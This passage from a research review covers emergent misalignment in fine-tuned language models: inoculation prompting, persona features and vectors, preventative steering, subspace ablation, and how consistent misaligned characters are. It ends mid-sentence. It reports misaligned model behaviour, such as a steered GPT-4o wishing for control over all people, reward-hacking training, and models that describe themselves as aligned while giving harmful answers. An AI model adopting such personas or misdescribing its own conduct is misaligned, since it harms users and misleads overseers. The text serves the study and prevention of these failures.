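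Inoculation prompting is a training technique based on the control. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to ask for the unwanted trait during training, then removed the prompt for testing. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish, with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of each example. When tested without the prompt, the model often wrote in capitals but answered new questions in English.

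They then tried three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that exploit how a task is scored, and harmless but unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the misalignment from all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. With insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them did not.

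Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt explains away the apparent malice by making the bad code reflect an instruction to play a villain, so the Assistant's usual character need not change. More generally, they suggest that the prompt makes the answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model everywhere. The Spanish experiment fits the general explanation better, since a choice of language has little to do with morals. A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found in a small test that how strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training predicted its effect during training, as both explanations would lead us to expect.

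The two explanations differ over answers that are surprising but not malicious. For example, training on answers that express a taste for recorder solos still caused some misalignment. The inference account could explain this by counting odd tastes as a sign of malice, but an account that flexible could probably explain almost any result after the fact.

Inoculated models also respond to prompts in ways that are hard to explain as sensible inference. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, but they did so substantially more often when told never to adopt unexpected characters. That instruction means the opposite of the training instruction but shares most of its words, so the models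 seem to have associated the behavior with the wording as well as the meaning.

### How far the persona selection model goes

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model applies the inference account to AI assistants in general. It implies that bad content in training data threatens a model's values mainly through what that content suggests about the Assistant.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this idea. Fine-tuning on certain human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. In the question-and-answer data, the Assistant itself gave the bad answers. However, a model had also rewritten the text, and Vetter and colleagues note that the model's phrasing may have contributed to the misalignment.

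In the strictest version of the theory, a fine-tuned model is the same text predictor with new evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues consider this somewhat too strong. They cite studies that found features present only after post-training. These made up under 1% of features in one case and often related to behaviours such as refusal. If post-training builds some of the mechanisms for refusal from scratch, refusal could fail while the rest of the character stays the same, much as component pruning predicts.

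Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that their theory does not predict how coherent the new character will be.

### Broad change as the easier solution

Researchers still don't agree on why narrow data has such broad effects, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the question contested. One rival account is that a broad change may be the easiest way for training to fit the data. This account doesn't require the model to treat the data as evidence about its author.

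Soligo and colleagues argue for this in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the paper found that the general solution is much easier to achieve than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the parameters reduces the training error a lot, and stable if slight disturbances do not undo it.

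A broad solution might be more efficient than a narrow one because it can require a smaller change to the network. Suppose a network already has a direction that makes its answers harmful on every topic, and moving one unit along it is enough to fit a dataset of bad financial advice. To be harmful only about finance, the network would need a second change that cancels the harm on other topics. If that change is also one unit long and at right angles to the first, the total distance is √2, or about 1.41 units. The dataset covers only finance, so the extra movement would not improve the fit.

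Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They found no run that fitted the training data at least as well as another while staying clearly better aligned on other topics. This supports Soligo and colleagues, although it covers only one model and one dataset, and varying the schedule is a fairly indirect way to search.

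Narrow solutions do not seem hard to find once the data favour them. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures, harmless chat kept GPT-4o almost entirely aligned on the standard questions even when it made up only 10% of the data. The broad solution fits the data well when every example is bad, but it fits poorly once some examples require good behaviour in ordinary conversation.

If this account is right, fine-tuning favours whichever values require the smallest change to the existing network, whether those values are narrow or broad. In Ngo's example, an AI that had valued all resources came to value only money, because the narrower value was simpler. For a model trained on bad financial advice, general harmfulness may be simpler than harmfulness about money alone, because the network already represents it. A good value is then at risk when the easiest way to fit new data removes it. But Soligo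 and colleagues compared ways of learning bad behaviour, so their result does not show that a model with many good values gradually reduces them to a few simple ones.

The two accounts are compatible. Marks and colleagues themselves argue that training tends to reuse characters because this is a simple way to fit the data. But the accounts lead to different expectations when the format of the data changes. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as programming tasks without changing its content, and compared models trained on the two versions. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. The code format produced much less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. Bad medical advice should reveal about as much about its author in either form, so the inference account gives little reason to expect such a large gap. The gap could still fit that account if a faulty function looks more like an honest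 mistake than bad advice to a patient does.

### Models that learn the task first

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (May 2026), Schreiber and Goldstein examine when during training the misalignment appears. They trained models for one pass over 5,400 coding examples in batches of 128 and saved a checkpoint about every five steps. At each checkpoint, they compared a model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, looking for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly less aligned.

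Seven runs ended in emergent misalignment. By the last safe checkpoint, these models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill on average. Stopping there would have avoided the misalignment in all seven runs, keeping at least 90% of the skill in five of them and 75% and 87% in the other two. DeepSeek-V3.1 was safe until step 8 of about 40, after roughly 1,000 examples. The safe checkpoints could still have had a difference too small to be statistically significant. OpenAI's service does not give access to checkpoints, so the test on GPT-4o used a lower learning rate instead. Cutting it to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

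The inference account can easily fit the delay. If the odds of the bad character start at 1 to 10,000, a likelihood ratio of 1.009 per example would bring them to even after about 1,000 examples. But a different ratio would fit a different delay equally well, so the fit gives the account little support.

The order of events is a bigger problem. In the simplest mixture, a model writes more insecure code only because the bad character gains weight, so skill and misalignment should rise together. If training instead teaches the helpful character to write insecure code, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 and further examples stop favouring the bad character. Misalignment should then stop growing at about the point where Schreiber and Goldstein saw it begin.

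One possible answer is that the skill score levels off before learning does. A model that always writes insecure code can still get better at predicting the exact answers in the dataset, and a shift in character might help it do so. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually kept rising as the training error fell, which is consistent with this. The shift may also begin long before it affects graded answers, because gradient training is slow to change a character's weight when that weight is very small. Measurements inside the network from the first training step would be a better test. Late onset is not evidence for persona switching over component pruning, because Springer and colleagues' curvature theory also predicts that a value will seem stable for a while and then fail quickly.

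The models did not always learn the task before they became less aligned. In two of the coding runs, scores on TruthfulQA fell almost from the start, when the models had learned 6% of the skill or none of it. All twelve models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became less aligned, on average after only 38.6% of the task progress. Stopping training early could not prevent this while keeping 90% of the skill. The inference account would predict faster change here, since reckless advice to a patient is stronger evidence of bad character than a security hole. Schreiber and Goldstein offer the simpler explanation that their alignment test covers safety and harm, so training on dangerous medical advice came close to teaching the wrong answers directly.

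## How persona directions are found in a model and tested

If training a model on a narrow fault changes its character, the change should be visible in its activations. Researchers have looked for it by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, by contrasting prompts that ask for opposite traits, and by extracting persona directions from a model before training it on harmful data.

Tests of a persona direction support claims of different strength. If the direction is more active in misaligned models, that is only a correlation. If adding it to a well-behaved model makes the model misaligned, the direction is sufficient for misalignment. If misalignment cannot develop without it, the direction is necessary. A direction can be sufficient without being necessary, because a network may be able to produce the same behaviour in several ways.

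### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here *a* is the list of numbers that GPT-4o computes at its middle layer for one token (a word or part of a word), and *b* is a constant. Each *d<sub>i</sub>* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is its activity on that token. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active at once. The OpenAI researchers trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the concepts that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining.

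They then gave 44 questions to the original model and to nine misaligned versions of it. One version had learned from insecure code and the others from obviously bad advice in eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance. For each feature, the researchers subtracted its average activity before fine-tuning from its average afterwards, and ranked the features by this increase. A feature that rose from 0.2 to 0.9 would rank above one that rose from 3.0 to 3.5.

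The researchers tested the top 1,000 features by steering, because a high rank does not show that a feature affects behaviour. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to the original model's activations at every token, and kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment. For each, they looked for the greatest steering strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten features with the strongest control over misalignment.

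The most powerful of the ten had the tenth-largest increase in activity, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In one such passage, two captured airmen from the Second World War joke about firing at mansions. In chat data, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

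The feature is especially active on jailbreaks that give the model a lawless character to play. Its peak activity was higher on a random jailbreak of this kind than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, and higher than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. This is good evidence that the feature relates to characters, since the activity of a feature for harmful requests in general should not differ so much between types of jailbreak. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, some only loosely.

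Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. When a user offered to grant it one wish, its response was "unlimited control over the lives of all people". The direction is therefore sufficient to produce misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment, but this is weaker evidence that the direction is necessary, because subtraction can push the activations past neutral and so counteract misalignment that has another cause.

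In the main set of fine-tunes, the increase in this feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Its activity on a single question could be enough to tell the two groups apart, although questions chosen to bring out misalignment worked better than unrelated ones. The researchers could also have found the feature without those questions, since it came 58th out of 2.1 million when they ranked features using only the training data.

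Results from other fine-tunes suggest that the feature can become more active before the model gives malicious answers. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature became substantially more active, but the model's misalignment score was still 0%. A version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests also scored 0%, yet the feature was more active in it than in models trained on secure code.

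A model can also give misaligned answers when the toxic persona feature is not very active. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data sometimes made it slightly incoherent and occasionally malicious, while the feature stayed fairly inactive. Partly for that reason, the OpenAI researchers treat this as a separate effect from emergent misalignment. Their finding that the feature is active in every emergently misaligned model they examined is therefore partly true by definition.

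Another test helps explain why training would activate the feature. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona, with no other change, reduced its prediction error on every dataset of bad advice and increased it on almost every dataset of good advice. Training can therefore fit bad advice better by making the feature more active. Fine-tuning changes parameters rather than activations, but Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that a simple LoRA update can learn to add the same vector to the activations on every text. If that vector points along an existing persona direction, fine-tuning has the same effect as steering.

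The OpenAI team also used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it replies. In this reasoning, the original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. The retrained models sometimes mentioned a different character, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", and did so on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct answers. This fits persona switching well, but it is only a correlation, since a model could mention AntiGPT without that having much effect on its answer.

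### Building a vector from contrasting prompts

Researchers build a persona vector for a trait they have already named, whereas they have to interpret a sparse autoencoder's features after it produces them. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. To build a vector for evil, researchers have the model answer questions under an instruction to be evil and again under an instruction to be harmless. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that don't follow the instruction. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a pair of answers counts only if the answer meant to show the trait scores at least 50 for it and the other answer scores below 50.

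The persona vector at layer ℓ is the difference between the two average activations:

$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{+} - \bar h_\ell^{-}$$

The first average covers the tokens of answers that show the trait, and the second covers the tokens of answers that do not. To find how far fine-tuning has moved a model along the vector, researchers can take its average activation on some fixed prompts before and after, and calculate

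$$\text{shift} = \frac{(\bar a_{\text{after}} - \bar a_{\text{before}})\cdot v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. If evil answers average (4, 1) and harmless answers average (1, 1), the vector is the difference between them, (3, 0). If fine-tuning moves the model's average from (1, 2) to (2.5, 4), the shift towards evil is 1.5. The change of 2 in the second number does not count, because it is at right angles to the vector.

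Chen and colleagues found that shifts along these vectors predicted how a fine-tuned model's traits would change, and that steering with the vectors could strengthen or weaken the traits. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) highlights some limits that Chen's team reported. Bad traits tended to move together, so a model that shifts towards evil may also shift towards flattery, and the correlation alone can't show which direction matters. When the team used the vectors to monitor a model's responses to prompts, much of the correlation came from telling types of prompt apart.

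Other work using these vectors has the same weakness. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) associate emergent misalignment, hidden triggers and certain jailbreaks with overlapping directions for character. As Nadaf notes, they did not add or remove those directions to test their effects.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether persona directions exist before post-training, as the persona selection model implies. They extracted vectors for four traits, including evil and sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong), from 17 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model, but humour took much longer and had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. A second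 open model gave qualitatively similar results.

This supports the claim that post-training works with characters the model has already learned. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (an angle of roughly 73 degrees). Two very different directions can therefore steer the same trait, so steering a trait successfully does not show that researchers have found the exact direction the network uses.

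### Adding the trait during training

To prevent fine-tuning from making a model evil, Chen and colleagues added the evil vector during training and removed it afterwards, a method known as preventative steering. The more obvious approach would be to subtract the vector during training.

Suppose the model can fit its new data only if its activations move five units along the evil vector. Without intervention, training changes the parameters until they supply all five. If the researchers add five units during training, the parameters don't have to supply any, and the model returns to normal when the researchers stop. If they subtract five units, the parameters must supply ten, and the model ends up worse. Something like this seems to have happened in an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that Nadaf describes. Steering a seven-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during training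 raised its misalignment rate from about 24% to about 51%, while steering it along a random direction lowered the rate.

However, preventative steering does not fully remove a trait and can strongly affect other traits. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on answers that displayed either sycophancy or hallucination (inventing facts). Without steering, this raised the models' scores for the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the scores at the greatest steering strength, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded after training on hallucinated answers.

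| Model | Sycophancy, steered | Hallucination, steered | Harmful requests, unsteered | Harmful requests, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector affected refusal much more than it affected hallucination. Most of the change in refusal came at moderate strengths, where all three models still scored above 96% for hallucination. Scores on a test of general knowledge moved by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength increased, so the models had not simply become less capable. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects on refusal, and their direction varied between safety tests.

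Tang and colleagues suggest that training on hallucinated answers damages refusal and that steering may counteract the damage. If so, the vector affects more than invented facts. It could represent a broader trait, which would fit the persona-switching explanation, or it could just as well overlap with a separate direction for refusal. Each result comes from a single training run.

Chen and colleagues also tried penalising any change along a trait's direction during training. According to Nadaf, this failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions. No single persona vector was necessary for the model to acquire the trait, which is a reason to look for several related directions at once.

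### Extracting a subspace before harmful training

The OpenAI researchers chose their features by studying models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead fixed a set of directions using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with 14 billion parameters, before training any misaligned version of it.

The model first wrote answers to twelve questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sport and code. It then read each answer twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the writer as carefully cautious. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the activations over its words had to come from the instructions. Such a difference shows that the network encodes the instructions' description of the writer, but not that the model would act accordingly.

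Each activation contained 5,120 numbers. With twelve questions and 24 layers, Nadaf had 288 differences for each domain, and kept the four directions that best summarised them. Four directions define a four-dimensional subspace, which contains every combination of the four. Nadaf measured the overlap between the subspaces of two domains as

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{4}\,\lVert U_1^{\top} U_2 \rVert_F^2$$

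where the columns of each *U* are one domain's four directions, at right angles to one another and each of length one. The overlap is one if the subspaces coincide and zero if they are entirely at right angles. Two random four-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The average across the six pairs of domains was 0.513, which is 657 times as large.

That multiple is less impressive than it seems, because this method may give a factor of several hundred for almost any consistent difference in instructions. Nadaf ran the same procedure with instructions that varied the writing style or the topic. The overlap between domains was 0.801 for style and 0.455 for topic, or roughly 1,025 and 582 times the random level.

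Nadaf combined the persona directions from the four domains into an eight-dimensional subspace, did the same for the style directions, and found that about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace. The persona directions therefore represent more than a reckless writer's phrasing, though the boundary between persona and style could have fallen elsewhere with different instructions.

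### Removing the subspace and adding it back

Nadaf next fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at three layers. The operation is

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h$$

where *h* is the activation and the columns of *Q* are the persona directions at that layer. If the subspace were just the first of two coordinates, the activation (3, 4) would become (0, 4). This differs from subtracting a fixed vector because it sets the persona part to zero and can't push it past zero. Nadaf switched the operation off before testing, so the results reflect what the parameters had learned without those directions.

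The table includes this experiment and four related ones. Each number is the share of answers that a judge model rated as both misaligned and coherent.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal; 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove it from an already misaligned model as it answers | 17.7% | 27.9% with no removal; 28.2% with a random subspace removed |
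| Remove it from the gradient during training | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
| Keep only the part of the gradient inside the subspace | 11.5% | 26.7% with the full gradient |
| Add its main direction to the original model | 45.4% | 0.0% with a random direction added |

The last row is the clearest evidence that the direction is sufficient. The original model had no harmful fine-tuning, yet its rate rose steadily with the steering strength, from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At least 98% of the answers were coherent throughout this range, but still stronger steering made nearly all answers incoherent. The 45.4% figure depends on the scoring method, and Nadaf got 58.3% from the same answers by averaging them differently and including those close to the topic of the training data.

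The evidence that the subspace is necessary is weaker than the fall from 27.7% to 0.0% suggests, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. A training run that taught the model nothing would also have prevented misalignment from spreading. The model gave reckless answers to 90.2% of financial questions without the intervention and to none with it, although Nadaf had required in advance that this figure fall by no more than five points.

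Nadaf explains this by proposing that acting as a reckless financial adviser is itself part of the disposition that the subspace carries, so nobody could remove one and keep the other. Persona switching would predict this. But the intervention may also have left the model unable to represent any unusual character, and Nadaf did not run the test that could distinguish these explanations. The measurements don't help much either, because the narrow and broad behaviours are scored on the same alignment scale, and anything that made every answer look more aligned would have lowered both.

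The comparison with a random subspace is a weaker test than it looks, because a random four-dimensional subspace carries very little of a typical activation and the persona subspace carries considerably more. Removing another heavily used set of directions might also have stopped the training from working. Nadaf did rule out the possibility that the subspace matters only because it overlaps with a direction for the ordinary Assistant character. Misalignment stayed at 0.0% when Nadaf excluded that direction from the removal.

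Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, as Nadaf reports them, avoid part of the problem. Removing a persona direction throughout a LoRA fine-tune lowered broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model kept its narrow coding skill. Removing a random direction lowered the rate only to 4.4%. In a fully fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 21.4% to 9.8%. The reductions are partial, but they are better evidence that a persona direction helps narrow training cause broad misalignment, because at least the first model still learned the narrow skill.

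The subspace seems to matter less once misalignment has formed. Removing it from a misaligned model eliminated only about 36% of the misaligned answers. Either the trained model can also produce these answers without the subspace, or removal works less well after training than during it.

The gradient result needs a different explanation. Filtering the gradient stops training from making the selected matrices write directly into the persona subspace. The matrices can still write something else that later layers turn into movement along the persona directions, so filtering may achieve little. Nadaf similarly found that the persona part made up only 0.3% of the total weight change in misaligned models, and that subtracting it did not reduce their misalignment. Researchers can therefore know which direction in the activations controls a behaviour without knowing which parameters to repair.

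Nadaf also found that curvature was about seven times as high along the directions in which the weights of three misaligned models had changed as along random directions. Springer and colleagues' account of component pruning predicts movement along such sensitive directions, so persona switching and high curvature may be two descriptions of the same update. However, Nadaf did not measure curvature along the directions in which harmless fine-tuning changes weights, and these might be just as sensitive.

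All of Nadaf's own measurements come from one model, which reproduces emergent misalignment imperfectly. When Nadaf trained it on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. The classroom version of the same code, which should have been safer, gave 4.5% to 8.0%. So the model did not show the behavioural difference that is the best evidence for the inference account.

### Why a controlling direction need not be a character

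A direction can control a behaviour without representing a persona. Nadaf cites earlier work in which removing one direction stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. That direction is closer to a component for refusal than to a persona, and the researchers who found it did not claim to know what it represented.

The same could be true of directions that affect many topics. Suppose a network has a direction that represents whether the answer should hurt the user, and every later layer uses it. Adding the direction would make the model's medical, legal and financial advice harmful, and a judge would probably describe the result as evil. But the model might still be honest about its intentions and accept correction, and its sense of humour need not change. Broad effects show that many parts of the network use a direction, but they don't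 show that the direction changes a full set of traits.

Persona vectors are also easy to build for individual traits that don't amount to a character. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the method to 53 traits, including curiosity and resourcefulness. The term "persona vector" can make one such trait sound like a complete personality.

Beckmann and Butlin describe a character as a stable region in a space with several dimensions, where each persona vector gives only one coordinate. Two characters could therefore have the same position on an evil vector and differ in most other ways. They cite an experiment in which Lu and colleagues asked three models to play 275 roles, such as an analyst, a ghost and a bohemian, and averaged the activations for each role. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in a Gemma model, compared with eight in a Qwen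 model and nineteen in a Llama model.

The OpenAI results fit this description better than they fit the idea of a single switch. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with one of the sarcasm features introduced factual errors. Different bad datasets activated different combinations of features and produced different patterns of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any one feature.

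Some evidence suggests that a change of persona affects more than the content of a model's answers. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. In the ordinary Assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, the direction became strongly active for phishing. Adopting a character with its own preferences would have this effect, but a change that only made answers more harmful would not obviously do so.

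## Whether the misaligned model has one consistent character

If fine-tuning has switched a model to a new character, the change should affect more than its answers to users. Someone who gives reckless medical advice also has an opinion of himself, can recognise his own words and judges other people, so the model's conduct, self-description and judgements should fit together. If fine-tuning has only damaged a component, or taught the model a habit of harmful answers, the old self-description could survive unchanged.

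### Models that behave badly and call themselves aligned

In April 2026, Anietta Weckauff and colleagues tested this prediction in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They trained six copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each on harmful examples from a different domain. To measure behavior, they asked each copy 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous choices and sensitive social topics, and had a judge model rate the answers for harm. Each copy also rated itself on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned). It then read descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and chose the one it resembled more. It also saw one of its own answers next to one that took the opposite position, and picked the one it would be more likely to give.

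All six copies gave many harmful answers. The researchers asked each question ten times and measured the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer. This share was 97% for the model trained on security advice, 92% for legal advice, 87–93% for financial, sports and medical advice, and 65% for insecure code. However, the copies' self-descriptions fell into two groups, and the same split appeared in a smaller set of tests on Llama 3.1 70B.

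| Training data | Qwen: chose the misaligned description | Llama: chose the misaligned description | Llama: picked its own harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96–100% | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 96–100% | 76% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 14% | 41% |

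The Qwen model trained on financial advice picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time. The one trained on insecure code picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time and its harmful ones only 14% of the time. Weckauff and colleagues call the personas from financial advice and two other domains "coherent", and those from insecure code and the remaining two domains "inverted".

Persona switching explains the coherent models well. A model that answers as a malicious character will call itself malicious, even without insight into its own workings. The inverted models are harder to explain, though a defender of persona switching has several possible replies.

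One reply is that lying is part of the new character. A programmer who hides security holes in other people's software is unlikely to admit to being malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* gives this some support, since deception rose more consistently than other bad behaviours across its eight models and thirteen datasets. But the inverted models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on the scale of misalignment, against 0.04 for the original model, and a careful liar would have stayed near 0.04. The reply also needs a way to predict which datasets will produce a model that lies and which will produce one that confesses. Weckauff and colleagues could not identify what separates the two groups.

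A defender could also point out that people who do harm rarely think of themselves as villains. A lawyer who gives terrible advice may sincerely believe he is careful and fair, and he might well disown his worst advice if someone showed it to him. His character is still consistent. But the original model also described itself as aligned, so it is simpler to suppose that training changed the model's conduct and left most of its self-description alone.

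Some of the mismatch may come from the tests. A model with a one-in-ten chance of answering any question harmfully would give at least one harmful answer to about 65% of questions over ten tries, yet it would be right to say that it resembled the aligned system more. This could explain the mismatch for the model trained on insecure code, but not for the one trained on security advice, which gave harmful answers to more questions than any of the models that called themselves misaligned. The descriptions may also have fit some domains poorly. For example, one described a misaligned system that considered gender equality unnecessary, which a model that gives bad legal advice might not see as similar to itself. However, the same split appears when the models choose between their own answers and the opposite ones, a test that doesn't have this problem.

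Weckauff and colleagues also compared the models' activations. In every model, the direction that separated harmful answers from harmless ones was nearly at right angles to the direction that separated unflattering self-ratings from flattering ones. Fine-tuning could therefore change a model's conduct without changing its self-description, or the reverse. But this was equally true of the coherent models, so it can't explain why the two changed together in some models and not in others.

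In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model first on 600 examples in which the assistant claimed to be conscious, and then on harmful advice. It rated itself as more misaligned than a model trained only on the harmful advice, but gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate. How a model describes itself seems to be a separate trait that training can shift almost independently of its conduct.

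### Whether different data produce the same character

If every harmful dataset brought out the same character, the misaligned models should be similar internally. The evidence is mixed. Weckauff and colleagues found that the medical model's direction for harmful answers was similar to those of the legal and security models, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.72, but only the medical model called itself misaligned.

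Li and colleagues found much less agreement when one of the datasets was code. In an Olmo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles (−0.04). The researchers then removed a direction from the activations of the model trained on medical advice as it answered. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the share of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction from insecure code raised it to 15.28%. If both directions represented the same misaligned character, removing either should have lowered the share.

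The two directions might still belong to one character, because the direction extracted from a misaligned model depends partly on the format of the training data. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code but kept the content as reckless as before, the misalignment direction in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared the directions for four datasets in Qwen2.5-32B, after adjusting for directions along which activations vary a lot anyway. The directions for insecure code and medical advice had a similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeated training runs on the same insecure code gave 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs explains little of the difference between datasets. Drake and Eberstadt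 conclude that the misaligned persona is a set of partly related directions. This fits Beckmann and Butlin's picture of characters as regions in a multidimensional space better than it fits the idea of a single villainous character.

Small changes to a question can also affect how bad the answer is, which would not happen if the model were malicious in the way a person is. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions, in 200 different ways. Depending on the tokens, the average harm score for the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100. Some of this variation must be chance, because each average came from only thirty answers. But some of it was real, because a direction fitted to the original model's activations predicted the changes fairly well in the three models they tested, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

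### Whether the model can still keep characters apart

The inconsistency could also come from a decline in the model's ability to portray distinct characters, which Costa and Vicente propose and call persona-model collapse. This would be closer to component pruning than to persona switching, except that the damaged component would be the one that supports every character.

They tested the idea on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models. Each model came in three versions: the original, one trained on insecure code and a control trained on secure code. Every version played 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered a moral questionnaire in character. The questionnaire has thirty items, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. One item is about whether all children need to learn respect for authority. Each persona answered each item ten times, which gave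 about 30,000 ratings per version.

Training on insecure code made GPT-4o's answers more extreme. It chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before training and 73% afterwards. The share also rose to 48% in the control, so more than half of the increase occurred without harmful data. The contrast was clearer on a personality questionnaire, where extreme answers rose from 29.8% to 60.4% after training on insecure code but fell slightly, to 27.1%, after training on secure code.

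The models also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente define consistency as

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}$$

where σ̄ is the standard deviation of a persona's ten answers to the same item, averaged over all personas and items. Across the four models, *R* fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. In a model with exactly those losses, the typical variation between repeated answers would be four times as large as before after insecure code and two and a half times as large after secure code. Much of the instability is therefore a side effect of fine-tuning on code, whether or not the code is harmful. Harmless medical advice had a similar but smaller effect, lowering consistency by 26% in two Qwen models, against 38–47% for three kinds of harmful advice.

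Training on insecure code makes the swings between answers larger. When the controls' answers to an item varied, they differed by only one point about two-thirds of the time. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's ten answers differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of persona and item, compared with two after secure code and none before training. The tour guide, for example, might strongly agree that children should respect authority and then strongly disagree when asked again.

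General damage to the model is unlikely to have caused these swings. None of the four models had a statistically detectable loss on a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on 300 simple lookups that used the same answer format.

A harsher default character might also give more extreme answers, so Costa and Vicente asked three of the original models to play eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard and a cult lieutenant. These characters gave low ratings to care and fairness. Unlike any of the eight characters, the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated care and fairness highly, and they also raised their ratings of loyalty, authority and purity. They may simply have become more inclined to agree with everything. The result also fits the inverted model that Weckauff and colleagues trained on insecure code, which described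 itself as aligned while giving harmful answers.

### Counting the dimensions of persona space

If a model's characters are merging, its activations should vary along fewer directions as it moves from one character to another. Costa and Vicente measured this with the participation ratio,

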